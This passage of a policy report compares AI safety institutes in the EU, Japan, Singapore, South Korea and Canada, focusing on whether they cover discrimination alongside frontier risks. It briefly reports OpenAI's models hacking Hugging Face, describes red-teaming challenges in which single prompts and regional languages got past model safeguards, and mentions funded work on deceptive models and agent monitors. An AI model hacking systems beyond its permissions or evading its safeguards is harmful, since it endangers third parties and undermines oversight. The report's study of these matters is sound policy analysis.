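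The AI Office also supervises some finished products. The digital omnibus, an amending law published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed which ones in July 2026. The office is now responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for sectors with their own supervisors, including some systems from banks and police forces. The table shows how these rules apply to software that could discriminate.

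| System | Who supervises the underlying model | Who supervises the system's developer |
|---|---|---|
| A recruitment firm's CV-ranking tool, with no general-purpose model | – | National authority |
| A recruitment firm's CV-ranking tool, built on another company's general-purpose model | AI Office | National authority |
| A CV-ranking tool sold by the company that made the model | AI Office | AI Office |
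| A job-matching system inside a very large online platform | AI Office, if it uses a general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system | – | National authority |

In the third case, one public body could examine whether a model can help with cyberattacks and whether a product built on it discriminates against women. The employer using the product would still answer to a national authority.

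The law also gives the AI Office powers that the UK and US institutes lacked. It can order companies to give it access to the systems it supervises, and it can inspect their premises in the EU and copy their records. The UK and US institutes depended on developers' goodwill and had no access to the banks and employers that use AI.

### Can discrimination be a systemic risk?

A model can discriminate before anyone builds a hiring tool on it. Whether its developer must look for this depends on the legal meaning of "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, such a risk has three features:

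- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced ones.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

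The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it.

In the UK institute's career-advice experiment, a language model steered richer teenagers towards diplomacy far more often than poorer ones. This finding is a useful test of the definition. If millions of people used the model, the effect on society could be significant, and the bias would spread to every careers app built on it. The first condition is harder to meet, because weaker models stereotype people too. A lawyer could argue that the risk comes from human prejudice in the training data, not from the model's advanced capabilities. Another could answer that only a highly capable model is convincing enough for teenagers to take its advice.

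Social class is a further difficulty because EU equality law does not generally prohibit discrimination based on it. A similar gap between boys and girls would more clearly threaten a fundamental right.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

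Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. Developers must complete this cycle at least once before they put a model on the market, and report on it to the AI Office.

Every signatory must take four risks through the whole cycle:

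- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that, for anything else, signatories compile a longer list of possible risks from broad types, which include risks to fundamental rights and to the wellbeing of society. Discrimination is one of the examples. The developer then decides whether each possible risk is systemic for its own model. If it concludes that discrimination is not, the cycle ends there for discrimination, which is not an option for cyberattacks.

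A signatory therefore has to consider discrimination, and the Code calls for reading unclear lists in good faith. But the company makes the first judgement about whether to do any testing, and it has an interest in a shorter list.

### The dispute over the lists

The code's first draft, of November 2024, would have required every developer of such a model to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, contained 16 commitments for these developers, but it listed discrimination and other rights-based risks only for "potential consideration". Civil-society groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. These members complained that a voluntary code was narrowing a law that elected lawmakers had agreed.

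The drafters base their argument on the first condition in the definition, that the risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond the current frontier. The experts who chaired the work on safety called this the "core component" in a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. On this reading, discrimination by a hiring tool is a serious problem that belongs under the rules for hiring tools.

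The chapter's structure also suits some risks better than others. Developers have to define tiers of risk and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. This approach makes sense for hacking, because models get better at it as they become more capable, but much less sense for discrimination, which may increase, decrease or take a new form as models improve.

The critics' best argument is that the definition's second condition names fundamental rights. Parliament and the member states chose those words, but they have little practical effect when the list of compulsory risks mentions no such rights. The rules for hiring tools only partly make up for this, because they apply to recruitment products but probably not to a general chatbot that gives girls and boys different career advice in casual conversation.

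Not all experts regarded discrimination as a separate subject, either. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 specialists in fields that included weapons, critical infrastructure, democracy, and discrimination and bias. Three measures stood out as effective and feasible: reporting incidents and sharing security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. All three are useful for other risks as well as frontier risk.

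The drafters have the better case on the narrow legal point, but they applied their test unevenly. They kept harmful manipulation on the compulsory list, although the UK institute's persuasion study showed that manipulation does not require a frontier model. If manipulation counts as specific to frontier models because better models do it more fluently and to more people, large-scale discrimination could qualify for similar reasons.

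### Powers and staff since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

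The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Forkast (2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 developers and covered two subjects: safety and security, and copyright and transparency. Questions about discrimination could come under safety and security, but nobody has reported any.

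Events have pushed the office towards frontier risk as well. Its powers took effect days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

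The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, including "AI Safety" and "Regulation and Compliance", so the two subjects are partly separated even within the office. The office also has few staff for this work. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in July.

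Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) put the combined staff of the safety and compliance units at 71, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. The Code's chairs wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 to implement the whole Act, so the units would still be well short. The chairs pointed to the UK institute, which pays technical staff more, recruits faster and has no law to enforce.

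Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office then had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate as the adviser. He is an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. A team of security specialists with an adviser from that field will probably start with hacking and loss of control, whatever the Act's definition includes.

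### The digital omnibus

The EU postponed the part of the law that deals most directly with discrimination but kept the frontier part on schedule. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its powers over models. Nine days earlier, the EU published the omnibus, which delayed the rules for hiring, credit and similar uses until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out that the delay does not directly affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

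The European Union justified the delay on practical grounds, saying that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact points, according to a parliamentary briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Without a standard to meet and an authority to check it, a company can hardly prove that its hiring tool complies. But the governments that were late in appointing those authorities also voted for the delay.

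Some discriminatory systems may remain outside the new rules for much longer than 16 months. The rules will cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if its developer later changes the design significantly. Without such a change, the developer can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but a private employer could keep using an old CV-ranking tool indefinitely. General equality law still applies to that employer, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect discrimination before complaining.

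Although the omnibus retreated on some present harms, from 2 December 2026 it banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Its preamble describes the non-consensual images as abuse directed particularly at women.

The omnibus also made bias easier to study. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a company may need to know people's ethnicity, which EU data-protection law normally stops it from using. The original AI Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The omnibus extended this to developers of other systems and models, and to the organisations that use them. The data must be strictly necessary for finding or correcting bias. Because the company must delete the data afterwards and cannot share it, outside testers gain little from the change. The change also doesn't require anyone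 outside the high-risk category to look for bias.

### How much did the law protect?

Kyle removed bias from the UK institute's work in one announcement. In the EU, just postponing the rules on hiring and credit took eight months and the agreement of Parliament and the member states, and they kept the duty to look for discrimination. Abolishing that duty would require another vote, which is much stronger protection than any minister or president gave the UK or US institute.

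The law protected the AI Office's remit better than the work done under it. It did not set the number of discrimination specialists the office employs, and the omnibus provides for "adequate resources" only within the normal budget process. It also let the drafters of a voluntary code decide which risks every developer must test for.

That decision is not final. The omnibus confirms that following a code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act, so the AI Office could still ask a signatory why it had not assessed discrimination. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four compulsory risks. But the Code's chairs have urged the Commission to announce that it will enforce the systemic-risk duties only for risks specific to the frontier.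 If the Commission agreed, the office could decline to act on discrimination by general-purpose models without any change in the law, unless a court read the definition differently.

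## How did Japan, Singapore and South Korea keep broad remits?

The EU kept discrimination within its AI Office's remit by writing it into law. Japan and Singapore have kept bias on the agenda without giving their institutes any power to regulate, and South Korea set out its institute's tasks in a statute that names no particular harm. None of the three governments has publicly reversed its position as the UK and the US did. But the best-known work of all three institutes is guidance and tests of models that were already publicly available.

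### Japan's twelve ministries

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in December 2023, and it opened the following February. Its office is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, but J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), slides about the institute, lists twelve participating ministries and agencies, including the health, agriculture, transport and defence ministries and the national police. Five public research bodies also take part. The Cabinet Office runs a council in which the ministries work out policy, and a committee under the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, decides on projects.

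This arrangement probably protects a broad remit. Peter Kyle could drop bias from the UK institute's work by himself because the institute belonged to his department. A Japanese minister who wanted to do the same would have to persuade colleagues whose concerns range from hospitals to policing. The arrangement also has drawbacks. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), J-AISI contrasts its own position, working from the ministries' directives, with that of the UK institute, which combines policy and technical decisions inside one ministry. J-AISI also admits that projects are taking longer than ever.

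J-AISI's remit is loose. It covers effects on society, governance, AI systems, content and data, and J-AISI adjusts its scope as things change in Japan and abroad. The remit needed no amendment when AI agents became important, and work on bias could lapse without one.

Economic growth is among the aims of Japan's institute, as it was among Kyle's when he dropped bias. *AISIの活動紹介* (Murakami, 2026) gives the institute's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It lists the institute's roles as spreading trustworthy products, making Japanese industry more competitive through standards, and helping to prevent threats to national security.

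### Twelve things for a company to check

J-AISI's central publication is a guide for companies that build products on large language models. The institute published it in September 2024 and extended it to images in March 2025 and to agents in July 2026. The March 2025 edition, *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety (Version 1.10)* (2025), defines AI safety as a state that includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency. J-AISI cites the UK institute's 2023 founding paper for the meaning of "societal risks", and still did so in July 2026, 17 months after the UK had abandoned part of that paper.

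The guide has ten "evaluation perspectives", or aspects of a system that a company should check. J-AISI's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド (第1.20版) 概要* (2026) adds two more for agents. The table gives an example check for each.

| Perspective | Example of a check |
|---|---|
| Toxic output | Does the system withhold information that would help with cyberattacks, terrorism or weapons? |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Does it avoid steering users into choices that harm them? |
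| Fairness and inclusion | Does the answer stay the same when only a person's sex, race or similar trait changes? |
| High-risk and unintended use | Does it avoid causing injury or loss when someone uses it for a purpose the developer did not plan? |
| Privacy | Does it refuse to name a stranger from a photograph of the person's face? |
| Security | Can an attacker get past its defences with a carefully worded prompt? |
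| Explainability | Can someone check the grounds for an answer? |
| Robustness | Does it cope with garbled or mistaken input? |
| Data quality | Does the company know where its data came from? |
| Verifiability | Can someone examine the system at each stage, from training to use? |
| Autonomous behaviour (agents) | Can the operator see and stop risky actions, such as deleting files or gaining extra permissions? |
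| Interaction with outside systems (agents) | Does the agent avoid sending harmful requests or leaking secrets? |

Frontier risk and present harm are closer together in this document than in any from the UK or US institutes since 2025. The check for weapons information is under the same heading as one for discriminatory language. The fairness check that involves changing a person's traits uses the same method as the UK institute's career-advice experiment. The agent checks also cover a mild form of loss of control, because J-AISI wants companies to make sure that an agent keeps to its goal.

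The guide does not require these checks. It is written mainly for managers at the companies that develop or sell the systems, and J-AISI expects them to do most of the testing. The guide recommends outside experts only as a useful addition. It also does not require a company to tell J-AISI if it finds that its chatbot gives women worse advice.

Kyle objected that scientists should not decide what counts as discrimination. J-AISI leaves much of that decision to companies. Its definition of fairness, taken from the government's guidelines for business, covers race, gender, national origin, age, political opinion and religion. Under this definition, some bias is unavoidable, and each company must judge whether that bias is acceptable in light of human rights and cultural diversity. This spares the institute a political argument, but two companies could find the same bias and disagree about whether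 it is acceptable.

The guide also mainly covers a system's direct effects on its users, so job applicants ranked by a recruiter's software are at the edge of its scope. J-AISI wrote in 2025 that methods for evaluating wider social effects were still under discussion. That October, it published a separate study of how AI can harm society beyond the user.

### From the guide to a score

In September 2025 J-AISI released free, open-source software that turns the guide into a test. J-AISI's *AI セーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025 年度版)* (2026) explains how it works:

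1. The software sends the company's system a question from a prepared set.
2. A second AI model compares the answer with a description of what a good answer should do, and marks it as acceptable or not.
3. A person fills in a checklist on matters that the questions can't reveal, such as who is responsible for the system.
4. The software combines the results into a score for each of the guide's ten original perspectives and draws them on a chart.

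The first version had 258 automated questions and 92 checklist items, and handled only text. If J-AISI had divided the automated questions evenly, each perspective would have about 26, so one answer would change a score by about four percentage points. J-AISI sets no pass mark, because a medical chatbot should meet a higher standard than one that recommends films. It intends companies to use the scores mainly to compare a system before and after a change.

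The tool handles discrimination less well than the guide does. The second AI model marks answers one at a time, so it could accept biased career advice that looks sensible on its own. J-AISI's description of the scoring doesn't mention comparing the answers given to different people. Companies can add their own questions, but that alone wouldn't solve the problem.

About ten companies, including NTT, Fujitsu and Microsoft, tried the software between October 2025 and March 2026 and met monthly to discuss it. They complained that they didn't know how much testing was enough. They also pointed out that a model can answer the same question differently each time, so asking each question only once may give misleading results.

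J-AISI has the most integrated definition of safety among the institutes and treats security as one part of it, but its partner companies disagreed about whether the two belong together. Some participants said that separating them confused people in practice, while others thought that human values and attacks on computers were easier to understand as separate subjects.

### What J-AISI measures for itself

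When J-AISI began, it said it would do no research and development of its own. But its March 2026 annual report lists in-house capability for evaluating AI among its goals, and by July it had replaced its six teams with three groups, including one for evaluation research and one for safety verification.

The most ambitious project is JAI-Trust, which is building benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI in Japan. Eight groups are working on it, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026). They cover bias, harm from conversations with AI, misinformation, risks in particular fields, jailbreaks, information leaks, agents and security. Researchers on bias and researchers on agents are developing parts of the same set of tests, so the agenda is fully integrated. Nearly 500 people attended a presentation of the work in May 2026. The groups presented designs and plans,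 so it is too early to know whether the bias benchmark will reveal anything that existing ones miss.

J-AISI has also studied a frontier risk, testing in 2026 how well models could develop code for cyberattacks. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that the US institute also assessed, averaged 2.80 out of 16 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. J-AISI called the ability of open-weight models "limited". The scores mostly show how far the models were from completing the tasks, and better models have since come out.

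J-AISI's other projects deal with more ordinary uses of AI. It has working groups with companies on healthcare and robotics, and in October 2026 it added education and AI for maps and location data. Its plans for schools list emotional dependence on chatbots as a risk, which the UK institute also continued to study after it dropped bias.

### Singapore's search for stereotypes

Singapore's breadth comes more from several organisations working together than from the remit of its AI safety institute. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University became the institute in May 2024, and it provides tests that J-AISI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2025) describes as a contribution to international standards. Much of the country's testing work comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up. The foundation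 developed Project Moonshot, an open-source tool for testing language models, and J-AISI consulted it when writing the Japanese guide.

IMDA ran the largest exercise on bias by any government in the group. Its *Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an event on 5 November 2024 for 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. They came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. More than 300 people from seven countries took part online. IMDA's partner was Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that had just run the red-teaming for NIST's ARIA programme.

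The organisers first held workshops to decide what to look for. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, participants chose the three kinds of bias that most concerned people in each country. The workshops produced a list of 27 concerns instead of one standard borrowed from American research. IMDA also recommended consulting people in each country on how offensive an answer must be to count as harmful. This is another reply to Kyle's objection, since people who know the culture set the threshold that engineers apply.

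Participants then tried to make four models produce stereotypes in everyday conversation, in English and in a language of their own region. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* lists them as Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for South-East Asian languages. IMDA and Humane Intelligence used software to group the English answers by topic. They also read answers by hand, and participants helped them with the regional languages.

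The main finding was that participants could elicit bias with little effort. The trade magazine Campaign Asia reports that a single prompt was enough in 86.1% of the incidents of bias, and that nearly 70% of the incidents were in regional languages. Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and in eight Asian languages. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives* notes that bias about social and economic status was particularly prominent in languages other than English.

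The 86.1% is a share of successful attempts, not of ordinary prompts, and people who were hunting for bias found more of it than a typical user would. The 70% may reflect participants trying harder in their own languages. Unlike the UK institute's experiment, the challenge didn't measure whether a model gives some people worse advice than others. But it gives good evidence that companies had trained their models much more thoroughly to avoid stereotypes in English, which a test designed only in London or Washington would probably have missed.

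IMDA published the results on 11 February 2025, three days before Kyle announced that the UK institute would not focus on bias. Who makes the models helps explain the two decisions. Singapore imports most of the AI its people use, so a model that insults or misunderstands Malay speakers is a defective foreign product as well as a source of social harm. Japan has the same reason to want tests in Japanese. In both countries, research on bias partly serves the national interest, which may have made it easier to defend.

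Singapore has since changed the subject of the challenge. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* says that in 2026 more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether applications leak private data. Officials told GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* that safeguards that look strong in English can fail when users switch to another language or regional slang, so the lesson from the first challenge also applied to security. Like bias, leaks of personal data are a present harm. But IMDA studied bias one year and moved to leaks in another, and a single round of bias tests will not show whether newer models are any better.

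### South Korea's statute and its work on weapons

South Korea opened its institute (K-AISI) in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. The science ministry assigned it three broad kinds of risk: technical limitations of AI, misuse by people, and loss of control. The ministry did not name discrimination, but it can fit under technical limitations.

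The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives K-AISI a firmer legal basis than most of its counterparts. It defines AI safety as protecting people's lives, health and property from AI and maintaining public trust. The institute's tasks include analysing risks, researching policy and evaluation methods, working on standards and cooperating with other countries. However, the act permits but does not require the science minister to run such an institute.

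The Act also separates the two kinds of risk much as the EU's does. One set of duties applies to models trained with exceptionally large amounts of computing, and K-AISI's tasks include supporting work on those duties. Another set applies to "high-impact" uses, such as hiring and lending, where most discrimination would occur. The law gives the institute no equivalent task for these uses, so it can study a biased hiring tool under its general duty to analyse risks but is not required to.

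K-AISI's international work has concentrated on weapons. In August 2025 its researchers attended a workshop in Livermore, California, on how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. K-AISI's *[워크숍 소식] 미국 리버모어에서 열린 CBRN AI 안보 리스크 국제 협력 (8월말)* (2025) says the participants practised red-teaming and discussed benchmarks, including one on circumventing censorship.

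The Americans made a return visit in January 2026. K-AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) reports that about 30 of its researchers met 11 visitors from the State Department, two national laboratories and the US institute. They spent much of the time on biology. K-AISI also presented its "AI risk mapping", a way of identifying new risks and organising them to support national security. These were workshops and not published tests, so they are better evidence of K-AISI's priorities than of its findings.

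K-AISI also publishes a quarterly forecast. K-AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) explains that, for the third edition, researchers took keywords from three months of news reports and calculated which words were most closely connected with the others. "Regulation" came first on two of the measures of connection. Experts then wrote three scenarios, in which governments, industry or geopolitical rivalry shapes AI safety. The method is good for tracking what journalists write about, but it can't show which risks are growing, because a harm that newspapers ignore will have few connections however many people it affects.

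### Testing together

All three countries' institutes belong to the international network that governments agreed to form in Seoul in 2024. The network has ten members, including the EU, Kenya and Australia. Members have run three joint tests, in which Singapore and Japan were prominent.

The first joint test, in November 2024, was a pilot led by the US, the UK and Singapore to find out whether institutes that test the same model get the same results. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, summarising documents without inventing facts, and handling several languages. Small differences in how institutes set up a test can change the score, which matters if governments hope to accept each other's findings.

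Singapore led the second test and, with Japan, presented a report on it at the Paris summit in February 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages: English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Japanese, Korean, Malay, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated thousands of prompts and tested for privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. People and a language model both graded the answers.

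The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automatic grader sometimes disagreed with the human graders, so an institute that relies on automatic grading in a less common language could report an unsafe model as safe. This finding is particularly relevant to Japan because J-AISI's own tool depends on an AI grader.

The five subjects did not include discrimination, even though Singapore had just finished its bias challenge. The choice may have been practical, because ten institutes can agree far more easily on a shared test for crime than on one for bias. A request for help with a burglary means much the same in Telugu as in French, while a stereotype that offends people in one country may mean nothing in another.

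For the third test, the institutes moved on to agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cyberattacks. The institutes were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking the models, because an agent takes many steps and can fail at any of them. For example, it might complete a task correctly but reveal a customer's address on the way. Members published full reports on the second and third tests in July 2025.

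By 2026 IMDA was calling the International Network of AI Safety Institutes by a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US still chaired the network in August 2025, but the UK now coordinates it. The new name omits "Safety", as do the new names of the UK and US institutes. It describes a method rather than a set of risks, so members that study bias and members that refuse to can both belong without arguing about what safety means. The network's joint tests had already avoided that argument by covering only subjects that every member could accept.

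### Broad work without early access

| | Japan | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harm | Guide and testing tool that include fairness; bias benchmark in preparation | Bias challenge in 2024; data-leak challenge in 2026 | General duty to analyse risks |
| Frontier risk | Test of models' ability to write attack code; agent checks in the guide | Joint tests of agents | Weapons workshops with the US; risk mapping |
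| Legal basis | Government decision | Government designation | AI Basic Act |

The UK and US institutes became influential partly because developers let them test models before release. J-AISI signed agreements with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, but the Anthropic agreement is more modest than the UK and US arrangements. It commits both sides to exchange information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models, according to J-AISI's summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), which does not mention access to unreleased models. Participants in Singapore's challenge used models that were already public.

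Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. They warn that outsiders can rarely tell from such information the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company softened a bad result.

The lack of early access matters much less for bias than for frontier risk. A stereotype in a released model keeps harming people as long as they use it, so a test a month after release is still useful, and the developer can correct the next version. If an open-weight model can help someone make a pathogen, a test a month after release comes too late because people will already have copies. Japan and Singapore can therefore do useful research on bias with the access they have, while their research on the most severe risks will usually confirm what the developer or the UK institute already knew.

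Early access may also be part of why the UK narrowed its remit and these countries did not. An institute that receives a new model only a week or two before release has to choose its tests carefully, and it will usually put questions about weapons first. J-AISI has never had to make that choice in public. Because companies do the testing, it can add a twelfth perspective to its guide with almost no extra work.

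The breadth shows in some of the institutes' work. Singapore's challenge produced findings on bias that no other institute had, and J-AISI's test of attack code produced results on a frontier risk. But no published study by either institute examines the same model thoroughly for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. JAI-Trust could produce the first if its eight groups finish their benchmarks and apply them together.

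The three governments are also paying more attention to security. In June 2026, Japan published a draft revision of its national AI plan, only six months after adopting the original. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that ministers were thinking of advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and wanted to work more closely with developers and foreign agencies against cyberattacks. The draft also supported technology to detect AI-generated content.

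J-AISI and K-AISI held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 researchers and engineers attending. K-AISI presented its work on attacks that use images or sound as well as text, and J-AISI explained JAI-Trust, including its bias group. The two institutes also discussed how to evaluate models in different languages and cultures, but announced no joint project.

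## What did Canada, France and India ask their institutes to do?

Canada, France and India set up their institutes between November 2024 and January 2025. All three spread the work across several organisations instead of building one testing laboratory like the UK's. Canada gave more than half of its institute's money to an independent organisation that awards research grants. France brought four existing public bodies together in a federation. India chose a hub-and-spoke design, in which a government programme (the hub) selects projects for universities, companies and other partners (the spokes) to carry out.

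| | Canada | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Grants, plus a separate stream of government projects | Federation | Hub and spokes |
| Who sets the direction | A grant-maker for one stream, the government for the other | The national security secretariat and the economy ministry | The IndiaAI Mission, by choosing among proposals |
| Who does the research | Mostly universities; the National Research Council | Four public bodies | Universities, companies, nonprofits and a state forensic service |

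### Canada's two streams

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched the Canadian institute in Montreal on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million for five years. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists disinformation, cybersecurity breaches and election interference as examples of risks, and does not mention bias. Yoshua Bengio, quoted in the announcement, wanted robust safety guarantees for frontier models.

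The institute's office is in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, and its research has two streams. In the first, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funds projects that researchers propose. In the second, the National Research Council, a federal research agency, carries out government projects on priorities such as cybersecurity and joint projects with other countries' institutes. CIFAR received C$27 million, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026).

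The official remit covers both kinds of risk but doesn't mention discrimination. ISED's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page gives two examples of what the institute studies: synthetic content used for impersonation and fraud, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in Parliament, suggested an answer about "the most powerful AI systems".

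Bias entered the programme through CIFAR. In February 2025 its co-directors, Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, said they would start with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility of a superhuman AI threatening humanity's survival. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) lists bias and discrimination among the near-term risks, along with deepfakes, misinformation and privacy. A year later, Davidson described a programme that ranged from algorithmic bias to loss of human control. Canadian researchers had added a subject their government left out, whereas UK researchers moved away from bias after their government had put it in the founding paper.

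### What CIFAR funded

CIFAR announced 24 projects in four rounds:

- **June 2025:** ten projects at C$100,000 each for one year, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*.
- **November 2025:** two larger teams at C$700,000 each over two years, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*.
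- **February 2026:** four alignment projects at C$165,000 each for one year, which Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes as part of the international alignment fund led by the UK institute.
- **March 2026:** eight projects for a total of more than C$1 million, according to Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*.

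For the last round, CIFAR asked for proposals led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities (*Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, 2025).

The table sorts the projects by the harm they mainly address. Some could reasonably go in another column, especially those on political persuasion, which the EU's code of practice treats as a frontier risk when it amounts to harmful manipulation.

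| Round | Present harm | Frontier risk | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Detecting foreign disinformation; protecting search and chat systems from planted falsehoods; keeping private data and explicit images out of image generators | A guardrail that monitors AI agents; alignment through debate | Automated search for weaknesses in language models; autonomous chemistry laboratories; testing of robots, coding tools and self-driving cars; human control of AI coding tools; rules for agents in workplaces |
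| November 2025 | AI-generated evidence in courts; dialect bias | – | – |
| February 2026 | – | Guarantees for groups of AI agents; whether further training can correct deceptive models | How models learn, studied with simulated physics data; estimating very rare failures |
| March 2026 | Correcting false beliefs; Indigenous governance of AI; political effects of repeated chats; models' grasp of social context; false empathy in healthcare | – | Letting communities steer a model; certifying AI for professional roles; safeguards against persuasion in public consultations |

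CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, all of it in the first two rounds. By this sorting, C$1.7 million went to research on present harms, C$200,000 to research on frontier risk and C$500,000 to work relevant to both. The alignment round then shifted the funding somewhat towards frontier risk.

Only one project is mainly about discrimination, but it is one of the two largest. CIFAR's *Mitigating Dialect Bias* defines the problem as software systematically misreading a person's variety of language as toxic, inappropriate or harmful. For example, a moderation system might delete a friendly message in Nigerian Pidgin because it resembles an insult in standard English. The team of Canadian and African researchers is working with Pidgin speakers on tests, remedies and policy proposals. Canada's International Development Research Centre co-funds the project.

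Several of the other projects could produce methods that work for either kind of risk. Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, is studying failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. The difficulty is easy to see with a standard rule of thumb. If a model gets through *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly:

3 ÷ *n*

To show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, testers would need about three million requests without a failure. Better statistical methods could reduce that number, both for explanations of how to make a nerve agent and for replies that encourage a suicidal teenager. They would help less with the kind of discrimination the UK institute found in career advice, because it appeared as a large difference between common answers.

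Another team, led by the economist Clemens Possnig, wants to let communities steer a model's behaviour by quadratic voting. Each person gets a budget of credits, and casting *v* votes on one question uses *v*² credits, so three votes use nine. People can show how strongly they feel, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. This would partly answer Peter Kyle's objection to scientists deciding what counts as discrimination, because scientists could test a model against a standard that other people had chosen. But a majority could still vote for a standard that treats a minority badly.

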